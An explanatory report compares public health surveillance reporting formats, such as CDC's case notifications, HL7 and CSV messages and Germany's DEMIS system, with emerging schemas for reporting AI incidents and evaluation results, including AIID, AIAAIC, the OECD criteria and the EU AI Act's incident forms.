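# Public health surveillance data formats as a precedent for structured disclosure of AI incidents and evaluation results

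## What is a surveillance reporting format, and why compare it with AI disclosure?

Public health surveillance is the continuing collection, analysis and publication of data on disease to guide action. Health agencies use it to notice outbreaks, decide where to send staff and vaccine, and judge whether control measures are working. This depends on thousands of doctors, laboratories and local offices describing illness in the same way, so agencies use a surveillance reporting format, a set of written rules for what a report must contain, which codes it may use and when it is due.

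Artificial intelligence (AI) has no equally settled way to report incidents or test results. Developers, journalists, regulators and volunteers publish this information, mostly in their own formats. Public health agencies also started with data scattered across web tables and PDFs, and after decades of work, some of it still is. Researchers have begun applying disease-surveillance methods to AI incident records, so the formats those methods rely on are also worth examining.

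### From a clinic to a published table

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) runs the National Notifiable Diseases Surveillance System (NNDSS). According to CDC's *What is Case Surveillance?*, about 3,000 health departments send data to 60 state, territorial and other departments, which forward it to CDC. The system receives nearly 2.7 million cases a year across about 120 diseases and conditions.

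Suppose a child in Virginia develops a measles rash at the beginning of June 2026. (The child is invented; the counts below are real.) A doctor examines the child and a laboratory confirms the infection. State law requires both the doctor and the laboratory to tell the health department, a step that CDC's *How We Conduct Case Surveillance* calls case reporting. The doctor's report can go out automatically from the clinic's electronic health record, and the laboratory's from its own system. The health department then has to match two messages about the same child, which works only if both give the name, birth date, disease and test date in forms that its software can compare. Even dates can be ambiguous. Fairchild, Tasseff, Khalsa and colleagues (2018) point out in *Epidemiological Data Challenges*, a review of how health agencies publish their data, that 03-09-2005 is 9 March in some countries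 and 3 September in others.

Staff at the health department investigate, look for people the child may have infected, and decide whether to record the illness as measles. For that decision they need a case definition, the written criteria for counting an illness as a case of a disease. If Virginia and Utah applied different criteria, nobody could usefully compare their totals.

Virginia then sends CDC a version of the record that does not identify the child. This second step, case notification, is voluntary. The message follows a standard from Health Level Seven (HL7), which writes rules for exchanging health data. A CDC message mapping guide specifies the fields and codes for the disease. CDC software validates the message before the agency's measles staff receive it. The format saves considerable labour. CDC estimates that a response takes a state 20 minutes on average if it has automated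 its notifications, and two hours if it has not.

Publication is the last step. For the week ending 6 June, CDC's *Nationally Notifiable Infectious Diseases and Conditions, United States* (2026) lists 17 measles cases in Virginia that were acquired within the country, including the child's, and 106 since the start of the year.

Information can arrive late, or not at all, at any of these handovers. In late November 2026, the CDC had counted nine measles deaths for the year, while state figures suggested at least 14, according to The Straits Times' *US CDC reports nine measles-related deaths in 2026* (2026). The federal count had reached 12 by early December, according to Xinhua's *U.S. reports nearly 7,000 measles cases in 2026* (2026).

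CDC can publish different counts of the same disease. In early June, its data showed 2,030 confirmed measles cases for the year, according to Delta Daily News' *US measles cases surpass 2,000 for the 2nd year in a row* (2026). The weekly tables for the same period had 1,761 cases acquired in the country, and CDC's *Weekly cases of notifiable diseases* (2026) lists 52 imported cases among residents, for a total of 1,813. CDC's *About Notifiable Infectious Diseases and Conditions Data* explains that such gaps can arise because some CDC programs collect data on a disease separately from NNDSS, and may date cases differently, receive reports at different times or apply other criteria for publication. The gap doesn't necessarily mean anyone made a mistake, but a reader who has only the two totals cannot tell which reason applies.

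### Aggregate and case-based records

Virginia's 17 is an aggregate record, a single count for one disease, place and period. The notification about the child is a case-based record, which has one row per patient and columns such as age, date of rash onset and vaccination status. Epidemiologists call a file of these rows a line list. Anyone with the line list can count the rows to get 17, or count them by age or county, but someone with only the total can't recover the individual records.

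This matters when someone has a question that the publisher did not foresee. On its measles page, CDC (2026) puts patients with no recorded vaccination and patients of unknown status into one category. A reader can't get separate numbers from that page, even with good software. Some states also combine the two categories in their initial reports, so CDC may not have separate numbers at first either.

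Case-based records take more work to collect than summary counts and carry more risk to privacy, and agencies use both. For COVID-19, the World Health Organization (WHO) issued a case form, a line-list template and a data dictionary defining each field. It issued a separate form for weekly totals, as the Centre for Humanitarian Data notes. NNDSS also accepts both kinds, though CDC warns that summary data often lack details such as race, so rates for particular groups may be too low.

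### One count in three forms

In a PDF bulletin, Virginia's count might appear as a sentence: "Virginia reported 17 measles cases acquired in the United States in the week ending June 6, 2026." A person can understand this easily, but software has to extract the text in the right order, then match each number to its place and disease. If the PDF is a scan, the software also has to recognise the letters. Fairchild and colleagues treated this as a hard problem in 2018. Current language models do it far better, but they still can't reliably determine what the sentence omits, such as whether the 17 includes probable cases.

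As a table on a web page, the count has labelled rows and columns:

| Reporting area | Current week | Previous 52 weeks max | Cumulative 2026 | Cumulative 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virginia | 17 | 32 | 106 | - |
| West Virginia | - | 0 | - | - |

A program can copy these cells, though Fairchild and colleagues warn that such programs can break when a page's layout changes even slightly. The program must also interpret the symbols correctly. In CDC's tables, a dash means that the jurisdiction submitted no cases, "U" means that the data did not arrive or that CDC could not process them, and "N" means that the disease is not reportable by law in that place. These definitions are in notes below the table, and a program that doesn't account for them will turn all three symbols into zero. CDC's text file of imported measles for the same week is labeled "tab delimited data", a simple layout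 that any spreadsheet can open, but it contains a grid drawn with box characters.

The third form is a record with typed fields. The record below adapts the columns in CDC's *NNDSS* (2020), a weekly table on yellow fever and Zika, and adds fields for the condition, the status of the count and the schema version. MMWR stands for *Morbidity and Mortality Weekly Report*, the CDC bulletin whose numbered weeks run from Sunday to Saturday.

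| Field | Type | Value |
|---|---|---|
| reporting_area | text | VIRGINIA |
| mmwr_year | number | 2026 |
| mmwr_week | number, 1 to 53 | 22 |
| condition | code from a fixed list | measles, indigenous |
| current_week | whole number | 17 |
| current_week_flag | one of the permitted symbols | (empty) |
| count_status | provisional or final | provisional |
| schema_version | text | 1.0 |

This record is machine-readable, which means software can interpret its values without a person's help. A program can add Virginia's 17 to Pennsylvania's 20, reject a record for week 60, or join the count to a population figure. Because the flag has its own field, the program can keep a missing count as missing instead of treating it as zero.

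CDC offers its weekly tables through *NNDSS Weekly Data* as downloads in CSV, JSON and XML, three common formats for structured data. These formats do not guarantee that similar columns use the same data type. In the 2020 table, the cumulative count was a number for Zika but text for yellow fever, so a program that handled one column could fail on the other.

### Schema, version, cadence, revision and denominator

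The left and middle columns of the last table form a small schema, a formal description of the fields a record may or must contain, with their types and permitted values. The schema version is the numbered edition of the schema to which a record conforms. If CDC began to include probable measles cases, 17 cases under the new rule would be a different finding from 17 under the old one, and a version number on each record would let software distinguish them. CDC made this kind of change for novel influenza A in September 2024 and explained it in a footnote, which CDC's *Weekly cases of notifiable diseases* (2025) still carried more than a year later. Software will probably miss a footnote that a human reader could act on.

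Cadence means when reports are due, either on a fixed calendar or within a set time after an event. Virginia's record belongs to a weekly series, which a break in the calendar can badly distort. *Measles Update* (Parkinson, 2026) noted that national measles cases rose by 904 in the first CDC report after Thanksgiving, compared with 201 in the report before it. Because of the holiday, the later figure covered nine days. If the earlier one covered five, as CDC's usual Thursday cut-off implies, the daily rate rose from about 40 to about 100. That is still a steep rise, but it is about 2.5-fold, compared with 4.5-fold in the raw counts.

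A revision is a later change to a value already reported. *CDC Reporting 2,065 Confirmed Measles Cases* (2025) put the national measles total for 2025 at 2,065 on 31 December. CIDRAP's *US measles total approaches 1,300 infections* (2026) put it at 2,258, when the 2026 count had reached 1,281. By August 2026 CDC put the 2025 total at 2,289, 11% above the 31 December figure. Each of these is a snapshot, the data as they stood on a stated date. Most of the growth is presumably backfill, the increase in past counts as late reports arrive, although a few cases may be new ones from the first days of January, which CDC assigned to the last week of 2025. Revisions can also lower a count, as when the number of outbreaks for 2025 fell from 49 to 48. CDC's *Notifiable Infectious Disease Data Tables* warns that for most conditions the provisional count for a year does not match the final one.

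The denominator is the measure of exposure, such as population, miles driven or model use, that turns a count into a rate. By early June 2026, South Carolina had 678 measles cases acquired in the United States and Utah had 481. But South Carolina has roughly 5.5 million people and Utah roughly 3.5 million, so Utah had the higher rate, at about 14 cases per 100,000 people compared with about 12 in South Carolina.

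### The AI counterparts

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system is implicated in harm. Some definitions also include near misses, which could have caused harm but did not. An incident report is roughly equivalent to the notification about the child in Virginia. It records what happened, when, to whom, and which system was involved. An evaluation result is a score or finding from testing a model, together with the conditions of the test.

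Information about AI incidents and evaluation results appears in different places. The public learns of incidents mainly from news stories, which volunteers and research groups gather into databases, and from accounts that developers choose to post. Some incidents are also reported to governments on legal forms. California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws on the most capable AI models that cover incident reporting, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank. Evaluation results appear in system cards (the documents that developers publish with new models), in research papers and on leaderboards, which rank models by score.

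Incidents happen whether or not anyone records them. An evaluation happens only when someone chooses a model, a set of questions and a number of attempts, and the public sees the result only if someone releases it. If no incident is recorded, either nothing went wrong or nobody reported it, and CDC uses symbols to try to reduce that ambiguity. A missing evaluation result may mean that nobody ran the test, or that somebody ran it and withheld a score they disliked. Incident counts are also hard to interpret without knowing how much people used the system, which outsiders seldom know, whereas a score of 80 out of 100 questions is already a rate. The measles chain is therefore a closer model for incidents than for evaluations, which are more like medical laboratory results because they are hard to interpret without the name and method of the test.

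Incident reports and evaluation results cannot replace each other. *Adverse Event Reporting for AI* (2025), a policy brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), argues that pre-release tests cannot fully anticipate how models will behave in use, and that private companies hold most of the information about what happens once models are released.

The comparison is weakest on that last point. Virginia's health department did not cause the child's measles and does not compete with Utah's for customers. Health departments are not perfectly neutral, since a large outbreak can embarrass officials, and CDC lists officials' resources and priorities among the factors that affect how complete reporting is. But the doctor and the laboratory each hold their own evidence of the case, and each has a legal duty to report it. An AI developer reports on its own product, often from logs that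 nobody else can see, and its rivals decide what to report about theirs. A company that looks hard for failures and publishes them all may appear more dangerous than a competitor that barely looks. A shared schema would make an empty field easier to spot, but it would not give either company a reason to fill it in honestly.

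## How did public health agencies move from web tables to standard formats?

Health departments' move to common formats has taken decades and is still unfinished, even though they have much less reason than AI companies to hide data from one another. They had to exchange case records among themselves in a common form and publish counts that outsiders' software could read, and an agency could do one well and the other badly.

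### What researchers found on agency websites

By 2018 the internet was the main place to find disease counts, and each agency published them in its own way. *Epidemiological Data Challenges*, a review by Fairchild and colleagues, reported that gathering and cleaning the data often took longer than analysing them.

Website design caused some of the trouble. The Robert Koch Institute (RKI), Germany's national public health institute, offered unusually detailed counts, by county and week, through a site called SurvStat. But the page reloaded whenever a user changed a filter, so researchers who wanted the data in bulk had to write software to imitate a person's clicks. During the Zika epidemic, Brazil's Ministry of Health kept two lists of the same official bulletins on mosquito-borne diseases. When the reviewers captured both at the same moment, one list ran to week 38 of 2016 and the other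 stopped at week 21, about four months earlier.

The files caused other problems. Many weekly reports from the Philippines were PDFs of scanned paper. Agencies that published spreadsheets sometimes renamed or reordered the columns. This can be worse than a page a program cannot read, because the program may keep running and return the wrong numbers. This could happen, for example, if a program takes deaths from the fourth column and the agency inserts a new column before that one.

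Some data were not online. When asked for more detail, one ministry of health sent a five-page form that restricted how the data could be used and shared, and warned that approval could take three months.

Fairchild and colleagues ended with nine recommendations. Several require few resources, such as writing dates in the international standard format, stating the case definition and distinguishing zero from unknown. Others require more, including a searchable website and an application programming interface (API), which lets a program request data directly. They acknowledged that their advice would mostly help well-funded institutions, although researchers often most need data from places that struggle to monitor disease.

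### Project Tycho and EpiJSON

Some researchers standardised the data after publication. Project Tycho, at the University of Pittsburgh, digitised US weekly disease reports going back to 1888. It later regrouped its counts into 360 datasets, each with an identifier and metadata describing what the data cover and where they came from. This made more than a century of reports usable by software, but it took a great deal of work and could not recover details the weekly tables omitted, such as each patient's age.

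In 2016 Finnie and colleagues proposed EpiJSON, a format that agencies could use from the start. It adapts JSON to disease records and has set places for locations and metadata. Two years later, few agencies had adopted it, and its only software library was in R, a programming language popular with statisticians. The format was also wordy. *Epidemiological Data Challenges* recommended it, but illustrated JSON with a simpler example because a complete EpiJSON example would have taken up too much of the paper.

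An agency that already posted a spreadsheet had little to gain from EpiJSON. Its own staff could read the spreadsheet, and EpiJSON would have saved time for researchers elsewhere.

### From NETSS records to coded messages

CDC had more influence over the case records that states send it, because it runs the system that receives them. From the 1980s, states sent these records in the format of the National Electronic Telecommunications System for Surveillance (NETSS). A NETSS record is a short line of text in which the position of a character determines its meaning. The format is compact, but adding a new question means finding room for it in the line.

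CDC chose coded HL7 messages to replace NETSS. In an HL7 message each answer travels with a code for the question. The table shows the main parts of one line, adapted from a CDC example, that records where a patient may have caught a disease:

| Part of the line | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Line number | 12 | Position within the message |
| Type of answer | CWE | The answer will be a code |
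| Question | 77985-0 | The state or province where exposure happened, in LOINC, an international catalogue of codes for tests and observations |
| Instance | 1 | The patient's first place of exposure |
| Answer | 06 | The US government's code for California |

In the message, vertical bars separate these parts. A second exposure, in Oregon, would need another line with a 2 and Oregon's code. The message also includes English labels, but a program can distinguish a place of exposure from a home address without interpreting them.

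HL7 defines the structure of a message, and a message mapping guide specifies its content. For each data element, the guide gives a name, a description and, where the answer is a code, the list of permitted codes. HL7's requirements sometimes differ from the disease program's. In a field list filed in 2019, CDC noted that the program did not ask for patients' names, but that an HL7 message with an empty name field would be invalid. CDC therefore adopted a convention for filling the field.

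CDC divides the content into a generic guide for all conditions and separate guides for particular diseases or groups of diseases. A hepatitis notification, for example, combines the generic data elements with the hepatitis ones and includes the version of each guide. According to CDC's *FAQs* on modernising case surveillance, last reviewed in June 2023, the second version of the generic guide increased the core data elements from about 25 to 60.

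Few departments collect everything in a guide, so CDC gives each data element a priority. CDC's *MMG Implementation Frequently Asked Questions* defines four levels:

| Priority | Importance to CDC | What it means for the health department |
|---|---|---|
| R | Mandatory | CDC rejects a message without it |
| 1 | Critical for national surveillance | Change the data system to collect it |
| 2 | High | Plan to add it to the data system |
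| 3 | Lower | Send it if the system already collects it |

CDC warns that the mandatory elements alone are not enough for national surveillance. A message can therefore pass validation and still omit information that CDC considers critical. If CDC made all of that information mandatory, it would lose whole records from departments that lacked one item.

### Getting a health department onto a guide

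CDC's *HL7 Case Notification Implementation Guidebook* (2017) describes how a health department implements the guide. The department first assembles a team and checks that its systems are ready. Staff then compare the guide with the department's database line by line in a gap analysis. The database will already contain some data elements and staff can derive others, but the department must add any mandatory ones that are missing. Finally, programmers write software that converts local codes to standard ones and builds the messages.

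The next step is testing, for which CDC provides invented patients for each guide. Staff enter these patients into their own system as if they were real, run the resulting messages through a CDC validation tool, and correct them until no errors remain. The tool also issues warnings, for example about an optional field that the department doesn't collect. Staff must investigate each warning and document those they can't resolve.

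A correctly formed message can still describe the wrong illness, so people check it as well. CDC's *NNDSS HL7 Message Mapping Guide Implementation Process* (2022) describes how CDC reviewers examine a health department's test messages, then a limited number of real ones, and then all of its cases for the year to date. The department switches to the new format only after these reviews. According to CDC's *MMG Implementation Phase 3*, the receiving software then stops processing messages for that condition in the old format.

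The department repeats much of this for every guide, and CDC's disease experts have to be available each time. CDC told planners to allow for conferences, system maintenance, seasonal surges in cases, and staff who had moved to other projects. Guides that cover several diseases take longer because more specialists have to review the messages.

Adoption is uneven within departments as well as between them. A state can send hepatitis cases in HL7 while still sending cases of another disease in NETSS. CDC's *Jurisdiction Implementation of NNDSS HL7® Case Notification Messages*, a map current as of January 2026, shows whether each state's messages for each disease are in pilot, onboarding or production. In a Federal Register notice (2026), CDC also estimated that about 90% of notifications arrive as automated electronic messages. That figure doesn't separate HL7 from older electronic formats,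 so reading it as HL7 adoption would overstate progress. Departments send the rest by fax, email, secure upload or web form, and the faxes and emails contain only weekly or annual totals.

### The pause, and the return of the spreadsheet

In 2022 a team led by the US Digital Service, a federal technology unit, interviewed 148 people from 8 state and 11 local health departments about how case data move. CDC published the team's conclusions, which were that the disease-specific HL7 guides burdened departments that had few technical staff and did not give CDC's disease programs the data they needed. The team also concluded that, at the current pace, it would take decades to bring every jurisdiction onto the existing guides.

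HL7 caused only some of the difficulty. Health departments struggled to build the messages and retire old systems, but CDC's disease programs had also failed to agree on common data elements, and departments had little time to spend on guides for rare diseases. A simpler file format would not have solved the last two problems.

CDC stopped developing new disease-specific guides and paused most onboarding. It exempted the generic guide, which is the only guide needed for 72 diseases, and the tuberculosis guide. Some states had hired people specifically for this work, and CDC had to suggest other tasks for them. The pause on onboarding ended on 20 March 2024, according to CDC's *HL7 Message Mapping Guides & Standards*.

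The Council of State and Territorial Epidemiologists (CSTE), the professional body that works with CDC to decide which diseases are notifiable, addressed the disagreement over fields. CSTE's *Core Case Notification Data Element Recommendations* (2025) standardises elements that apply across many conditions, so each disease program doesn't have to define its own.

CDC also began to offer departments a simpler format, CSV, which is a plain text table with commas between the columns. CDC's *Implementation Guides* lists CSV guides beside the HL7 ones. CDC's *NNDSS CSV Addendum for Case Notification in a Response* (2025) gives the rules for sending a minimal set of fields during an emergency. The California exposure is recorded as 06 in the patient's row, under the column "disease_exposure1.state_or_province_exposure". The columns can be in any order, which removes one of the problems that Fairchild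 and colleagues described.

The CSV file is a simpler way to submit data under the same schema. It uses the same codes as HL7, and CDC converts its contents into HL7 data elements for storage. A state can report a case in one format and update it in the other, as long as the case ID stays the same.

The simpler format makes other mistakes easier. CDC treats each upload as the complete record for the year so far, so a case that a state accidentally leaves out disappears from the final count. CDC also warns that Excel can alter values when someone edits the file, for example by converting a number to scientific notation. Excel often drops leading zeros, which would change California's code from 06 to 6.

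CDC has kept its near-term goals small. In its *Public Health Data Strategy Milestones for 2026*, it aims to bring at least three jurisdictions onto an HL7 version of the minimal emergency notification. That is far short of having 60 jurisdictions on dozens of guides, but a department that can quickly send a few agreed fields may be more useful in an outbreak than one still testing a long message.

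### Replacing the systems underneath

A format also needs software to carry messages and a place to look up the codes. For years CDC provided both through its Public Health Information Network (PHIN). In its *PHIN Sunset* plan, dated 1 September 2026, CDC scheduled all PHIN systems to close on 30 November and asked users to move by 2 November.

CDC expected the change in transport to be minor for most health departments. They would send the same messages through a cloud service called Mercury S3, using a new address and new login details. Departments that also used the old software to exchange data with other organisations would have to find their own replacement.

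Code lists, which define the answers a field permits, are a less obvious problem. CDC's older specifications refer readers to a PHIN website, PHIN VADS, for these lists. CDC planned to move them elsewhere and named the National Library of Medicine's Value Set Authority Center as one alternative. A repository for all the current lists on CDC's own platform was still "coming soon" in September. If a link breaks and nobody has kept a copy of the list, even an intact record can become hard to interpret.

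CDC has also moved notification processing to a new platform. To free its limited staff for that work, it postponed checking and publishing the final annual data for 2024 until 2026, according to CDC's *About Surveillance Updates*. Weekly publication continued.

### Germany's legal deadline

Germany set a date by law for the move to electronic reporting. Doctors and laboratories there must report certain diseases and pathogens to local health authorities within 24 hours, and until 2020 they did so mainly on paper. Reports already moved digitally from local authorities to the states and RKI. *Digitalization of the Mandatory Notifications System for Infectious Diseases in Germany* (Suwono, Rode and colleagues, 2026) describes how an electronic system called DEMIS replaced the paper reports.

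DEMIS uses Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources (FHIR), a newer HL7 standard that divides information into linked blocks. A laboratory report has one block for the patient, another for the sample, and others for the individual results and the overall finding. Laboratories can send reports directly from their own software, and anyone without suitable software can use a free web portal.

RKI and its partners began planning DEMIS in 2012 and building it in 2016, and a 2017 law required it. The system received its first report in June 2020, after COVID-19 had made the work urgent. By August 2025, all 376 local authorities could receive reports through it and 91% of hospitals had used it. By then it had carried more than 53 million pathogen notifications, about 94% of them for the virus that causes COVID-19.

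The portal was important for doctors and hospitals. Laboratories sent about 98% of their pathogen reports directly from software, but 82% of disease reports came through the portal. DEMIS thus achieved wide participation partly by letting people type reports into a form. The receiving authority still gets structured data this way, but the sender has to enter it by hand.

Participation has not guaranteed correct coding. Suwono and colleagues checked whether pathogen reports used codes from the permitted lists:

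| Item | June 2024 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| LOINC code for the test | 97% | 92% |
| SNOMED CT code for the sample material | 43% | 62% |

SNOMED CT is an international catalogue of clinical terms. Some laboratories coded every sample correctly, and others coded none correctly. RKI sends laboratories monthly reports on their data quality, and the coding of samples improved, but the coding of tests got slightly worse. Setting a legal start date for reporting was easier than fixing the settings in hundreds of laboratory systems.

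### European and global formats

Countries translate their data again when they pool it. The European Centre for Disease Prevention and Control (ECDC) long collected national records through The European Surveillance System (TESSy), and has since moved this work to a portal called EpiPulse. Countries submit data using shared variables and codes, so a German laboratory result may pass from the laboratory's own terms into DEMIS codes, then into the codes of RKI's older case software, and then into the European codes.

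Each translation can lose detail or introduce errors. Suwono and colleagues give an example from the second step. RKI's older software generally uses one code for the sample and the test method together, while DEMIS records them separately. RKI therefore has to anticipate which combinations laboratories will send and match each one to an older code.

Open data for the public has developed separately. RKI now publishes datasets as CSV files on GitHub, so researchers no longer depend on SurvStat for everything. The UK Health Security Agency offers counts through a dashboard and an API. These services are close to what Fairchild and colleagues asked for in 2018, but they are national, so anyone comparing Germany with Britain still has to check that the columns mean the same thing.

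The World Health Organization (WHO) is trying to help countries earlier, when they design their systems. *Surveillance Data Standards* presents a "digital adaptation kit", which includes a core data dictionary, standard indicators and the logic for decisions that software can support. Countries can adapt the kit to their own needs, which makes it easier to accept, but two countries that adapt it differently may still produce data that don't match. The initiative reports more than 200 participants across all six WHO regions, which shows interest in the standards but not whether countries use them.

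### What COVID-19 exposed

During the COVID-19 pandemic, the public came to expect daily disease data. Health agencies had usually published weekly, for specialists, but now millions of people were checking their figures. Johns Hopkins University launched a global dashboard in January 2020 and posted the underlying counts as CSV files, which researchers and journalists could download without requesting access. Britain's official dashboard soon provided an API.

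People were still copying numbers by hand for many of the dashboards. US states published tests, cases and deaths on separate sites with different definitions, and for the first year volunteers at the COVID Tracking Project, based at *The Atlantic* magazine, compiled them into national totals every day. Even changes to the Johns Hopkins files could break a program. In March 2020 Johns Hopkins renamed the "Province/State" column in its daily reports to "Province_State", and software that looked for the old name could no longer find it.

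England had a more serious failure that autumn. Laboratories sent their results to Public Health England as machine-readable CSV files, but the agency loaded them into an old Excel format that holds only about 65,000 rows, and any rows beyond that limit were lost. As a result, nearly 16,000 positive cases were missing from the daily figures between 25 September and 2 October 2020, and contact tracers received them late.

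COVID-19 also showed that agencies can adopt a format quickly when they need it. DEMIS had been in preparation for eight years when it received its first report, and it handled 388,339 notifications on its busiest day, in March 2022. But Suwono and colleagues attribute some persistent problems to the fast rollout, and recommend that similar projects allow time for refinement after launch.

### What made adoption slow or fast

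The sender of a standard record does most of the work, while much of the benefit goes to whoever combines the data. In the Federal Register notice, CDC estimates that states, territories and cities will spend 18,354 hours a year on the national system. About 65% of this time is for weekly work on modernising surveillance systems, 21% is for checking and submitting the annual data, and only 13% is for sending the regular notifications.

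Automating weekly reports saves each state about 87 hours a year, but CDC also assumes that each state spends four hours a week, or 208 hours a year, on modernisation. These are rough averages, and modernisation should bring other benefits, including more complete data. Still, the time a state's own staff would save on notifications is not by itself a strong reason to start.

A legal duty can change that calculation. German law set the start date for DEMIS, and local authorities could penalise laboratories and hospitals that connected late. Because American states notify CDC voluntarily, CDC has had to rely on persuasion, technical help and grants. CDC made progress on the HL7 guides a performance measure in one grant programme, but waived it when it paused the work. The law alone does not explain Germany's progress, since three years passed between the law and the first report, and the pandemic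 brought urgency and help from the national digital health agency. The two countries were also working on different stages of reporting. Germany was replacing paper, whereas American states already had an electronic format that worked well enough.

States could easily delay because CDC had promised to keep accepting the older format, NETSS, during the transition to avoid losing data. For tuberculosis, however, CDC had introduced a new case report for 2023 that no old format could carry, so a department without the new guide would have to enter the information by hand. CDC kept onboarding departments to that guide throughout the pause. With no older format to fall back on, states had a practical reason to finish, even though notification remained voluntary.

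Even a well-designed schema doesn't keep data current, because agencies still need money to keep publishing after they adopt it. At the start of 2025, CDC had 82 databases that it updated at least monthly. By the end of October, 38 of them were out of date, most of them related to vaccines, according to a study in the *Annals of Internal Medicine* reported in NBC News' *Many CDC databases are not being updated, most related to vaccines* (2026). CDC gave no explanation, so the study cannot show whether staffing, policy or something else was responsible.

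In an emergency, agencies have tended to accept data in whatever format it arrives. During the 2022–23 mpox outbreak, CDC preferred HL7 messages based on the newer generic guide but also took NETSS records, according to *Deployment of the National Notifiable Diseases Surveillance System*. States could also type cases into a short form or upload them in bulk. Some cases reached CDC by two routes, with different values for the same field. By default, CDC used the value from the notification system, but it let each state choose the other value.

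## What structured formats exist for reporting AI incidents?

AI incident reporting has no central recipient that, like CDC, can reject a record because a mandatory field is empty. Volunteers, researchers, an intergovernmental organisation and several governments have each written their own list of what a report should contain. Most of the lists cover what happened, when, and which system was involved, but they differ on much of the rest, including which events to record.

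### The volunteer databases

Two public databases, the AI Incident Database (AIID) and the AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) Repository, accept reports from anyone, and editors review each submission before publishing it. The AIID is a project of the Responsible AI Collaborative.

AIID's basic record is short, with an ID, a title, a description, a date, the alleged developer and deployer of the system, and the parties allegedly harmed or nearly harmed. (A deployer is an organisation that puts a system to use, such as a hospital or an employer.) AIID also keeps incidents separate from the reports about them, so five newspaper stories about one car crash add one incident, much as a health department matches a doctor's report and a laboratory's report to the same child. *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure*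 (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) counted 759 incidents and more than 3,500 reports in AIID in September 2024.

After an incident enters the database, annotators add further detail using taxonomies, which are sets of categories. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) describes two. One, by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, has 70 criteria, including the sector, the location and the type of harm. The other, Goals, Methods and Failures, has 18 criteria on what a system was for, how it worked and why it failed. Annotators mark each of its labels as known or potential.

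AIID hosts several taxonomies, on the view that reasonable people may classify the same incident differently. But *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) reports that nobody has applied any of them to the whole database. Someone who counts hospital incidents using CSET's categories will miss any that the annotators have not classified.

AIAAIC's basic record contains more information, including the country, sector, system name, technology and purpose. It also separates external harms, to individuals, society or the environment, from internal harms to the organisation, such as financial or legal ones. The repository covers more kinds of event than AIID. Agarwal and Nene found one entry about smog from gas turbines at an xAI data centre and another about industrial waste from a Microsoft data centre. Neither resulted from an AI system's actions, so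 totals taken from AIAAIC include controversies about the industry.

In May 2024, AIID offered weekly snapshots of its data in JSON, CSV and a database format, and AIAAIC offered a Google Sheet whose harm columns were open only to premium members (Agarwal and Nene, 2025, *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*). Neither had an API. Software can load either file, but combining them is harder because only six fields matched, and even that count depends on judgement. Agarwal and Nene treated AIAAIC's description column as equivalent to AIID's in that paper, but as a link to a description elsewhere in their paper on a standard schema.

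### A proposed standard schema

Agarwal and Nene proposed a schema of 30 fields. Four hold details about the submission that the database would not publish, such as the submitter's name and email address. Of the other 26, AIID's basic record already had 7 and AIAAIC had 18. Neither had the version of the application, the severity of the incident or its causes. The comparison slightly understates what AIID records, since CSET's taxonomy adds some of the missing information for the incidents that annotators have classified.

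The schema defines each field in a sentence but mostly leaves the permitted values open. Severity, for example, is "the level of impact or seriousness of the incident". The only severity scale is in a separate taxonomy by the same researchers for critical digital infrastructure, such as telecoms and power networks, which rates a nationwide outage as critical and a brief slowdown as low. A hospital or a bank would need its own scale. CDC's experience with its disease-specific guides suggests that agreeing on these specialised parts will take the longest.

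Avinash Agarwal works at the Telecommunication Engineering Centre, part of India's Ministry of Communications, so the schema could plausibly become part of a national standard. The researchers also want international bodies such as the International Telecommunication Union to develop common rules for incident reporting. A standard built on the schema would still have to define each field's type and permitted values before databases could exchange records without manual translation.

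### The OECD criteria and CSET's components

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) wrote its framework for governments that want to collect reports in a compatible way. Perset and colleagues began with 88 criteria from four sources, including AIID and a portal for product recalls. They kept 10 that appeared in at least three of the sources and added 19 that filled gaps. The 29 criteria fall into eight groups:

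| Group | Criteria | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Incident metadata | 9 | Title, date, country, name and version of the system |
| Harm details | 4 | Severity, type of harm, deaths or economic losses |
| People and planet | 3 | Affected groups, effects on human rights |
| Economic context | 4 | Industry, breadth of deployment |
| Data and input | 1 | Whether training data contributed |
| AI model | 3 | Whether the model contributed, usage rights |
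| Task and output | 2 | What the system does, how autonomous it is |
| Other information | 3 | Actions taken, steps to reproduce the incident |

Each criterion has an answer format, such as a date, open text, a checkbox or a list of options, so a programmer could build a database schema from the framework. Only seven criteria are mandatory: the title, the description, the system's relation to the incident, the submitter, supporting material, severity and type of harm. The date, the country, the name of the system and its developer are optional, and software could not reliably tell whether two reports that omit them described the same event. Governments that adopt the framework may make more fields mandatory, but then a record that is complete in one country may be incomplete in another.

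CSET's proposal is less detailed and more demanding. *AI Incidents* (Dixon and Frase, 2025) sets out components for a mandatory reporting regime: the type of incident, the nature and severity of the harm, technical data, the people and organisations affected, and the circumstances. It does not design the reporting form itself. CSET also recommends an independent agency that could investigate incidents and find information that nobody has at the time of the report, so the first report could be fairly short.

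### The European Commission's two forms

The European Union's AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents, and the European Commission has written one form for high-risk systems and another for the most capable general-purpose models.

High-risk systems include AI used in hiring, credit scoring and critical infrastructure. The European Commission's draft form, *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act (High-risk AI systems)* (2025), has a version number, 1.0.0, and asks for dates in the international standard format, as Fairchild and colleagues recommended to health agencies. It begins with the dates of the incident, its detection and the report, then asks the company to choose one of eight classes of incident, such as death or harm to property. A report-type field shows whether the report is initial, a follow-up or final, and the national authority's reference number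 can link reports on the same incident. The next part identifies the product, and most of the rest is open text on what went wrong, the likely cause, the remedies and the company's investigation.

The form seems to be adapted from one for medical devices. It has fields for the "manufacturer awareness date", a lot or batch number and a firmware version, which suit such devices better than chatbots. It also has a field for the "date and time of detection", but the required format doesn't include the time. The Commission planned for the rules to apply from August 2026, but the EU has since postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

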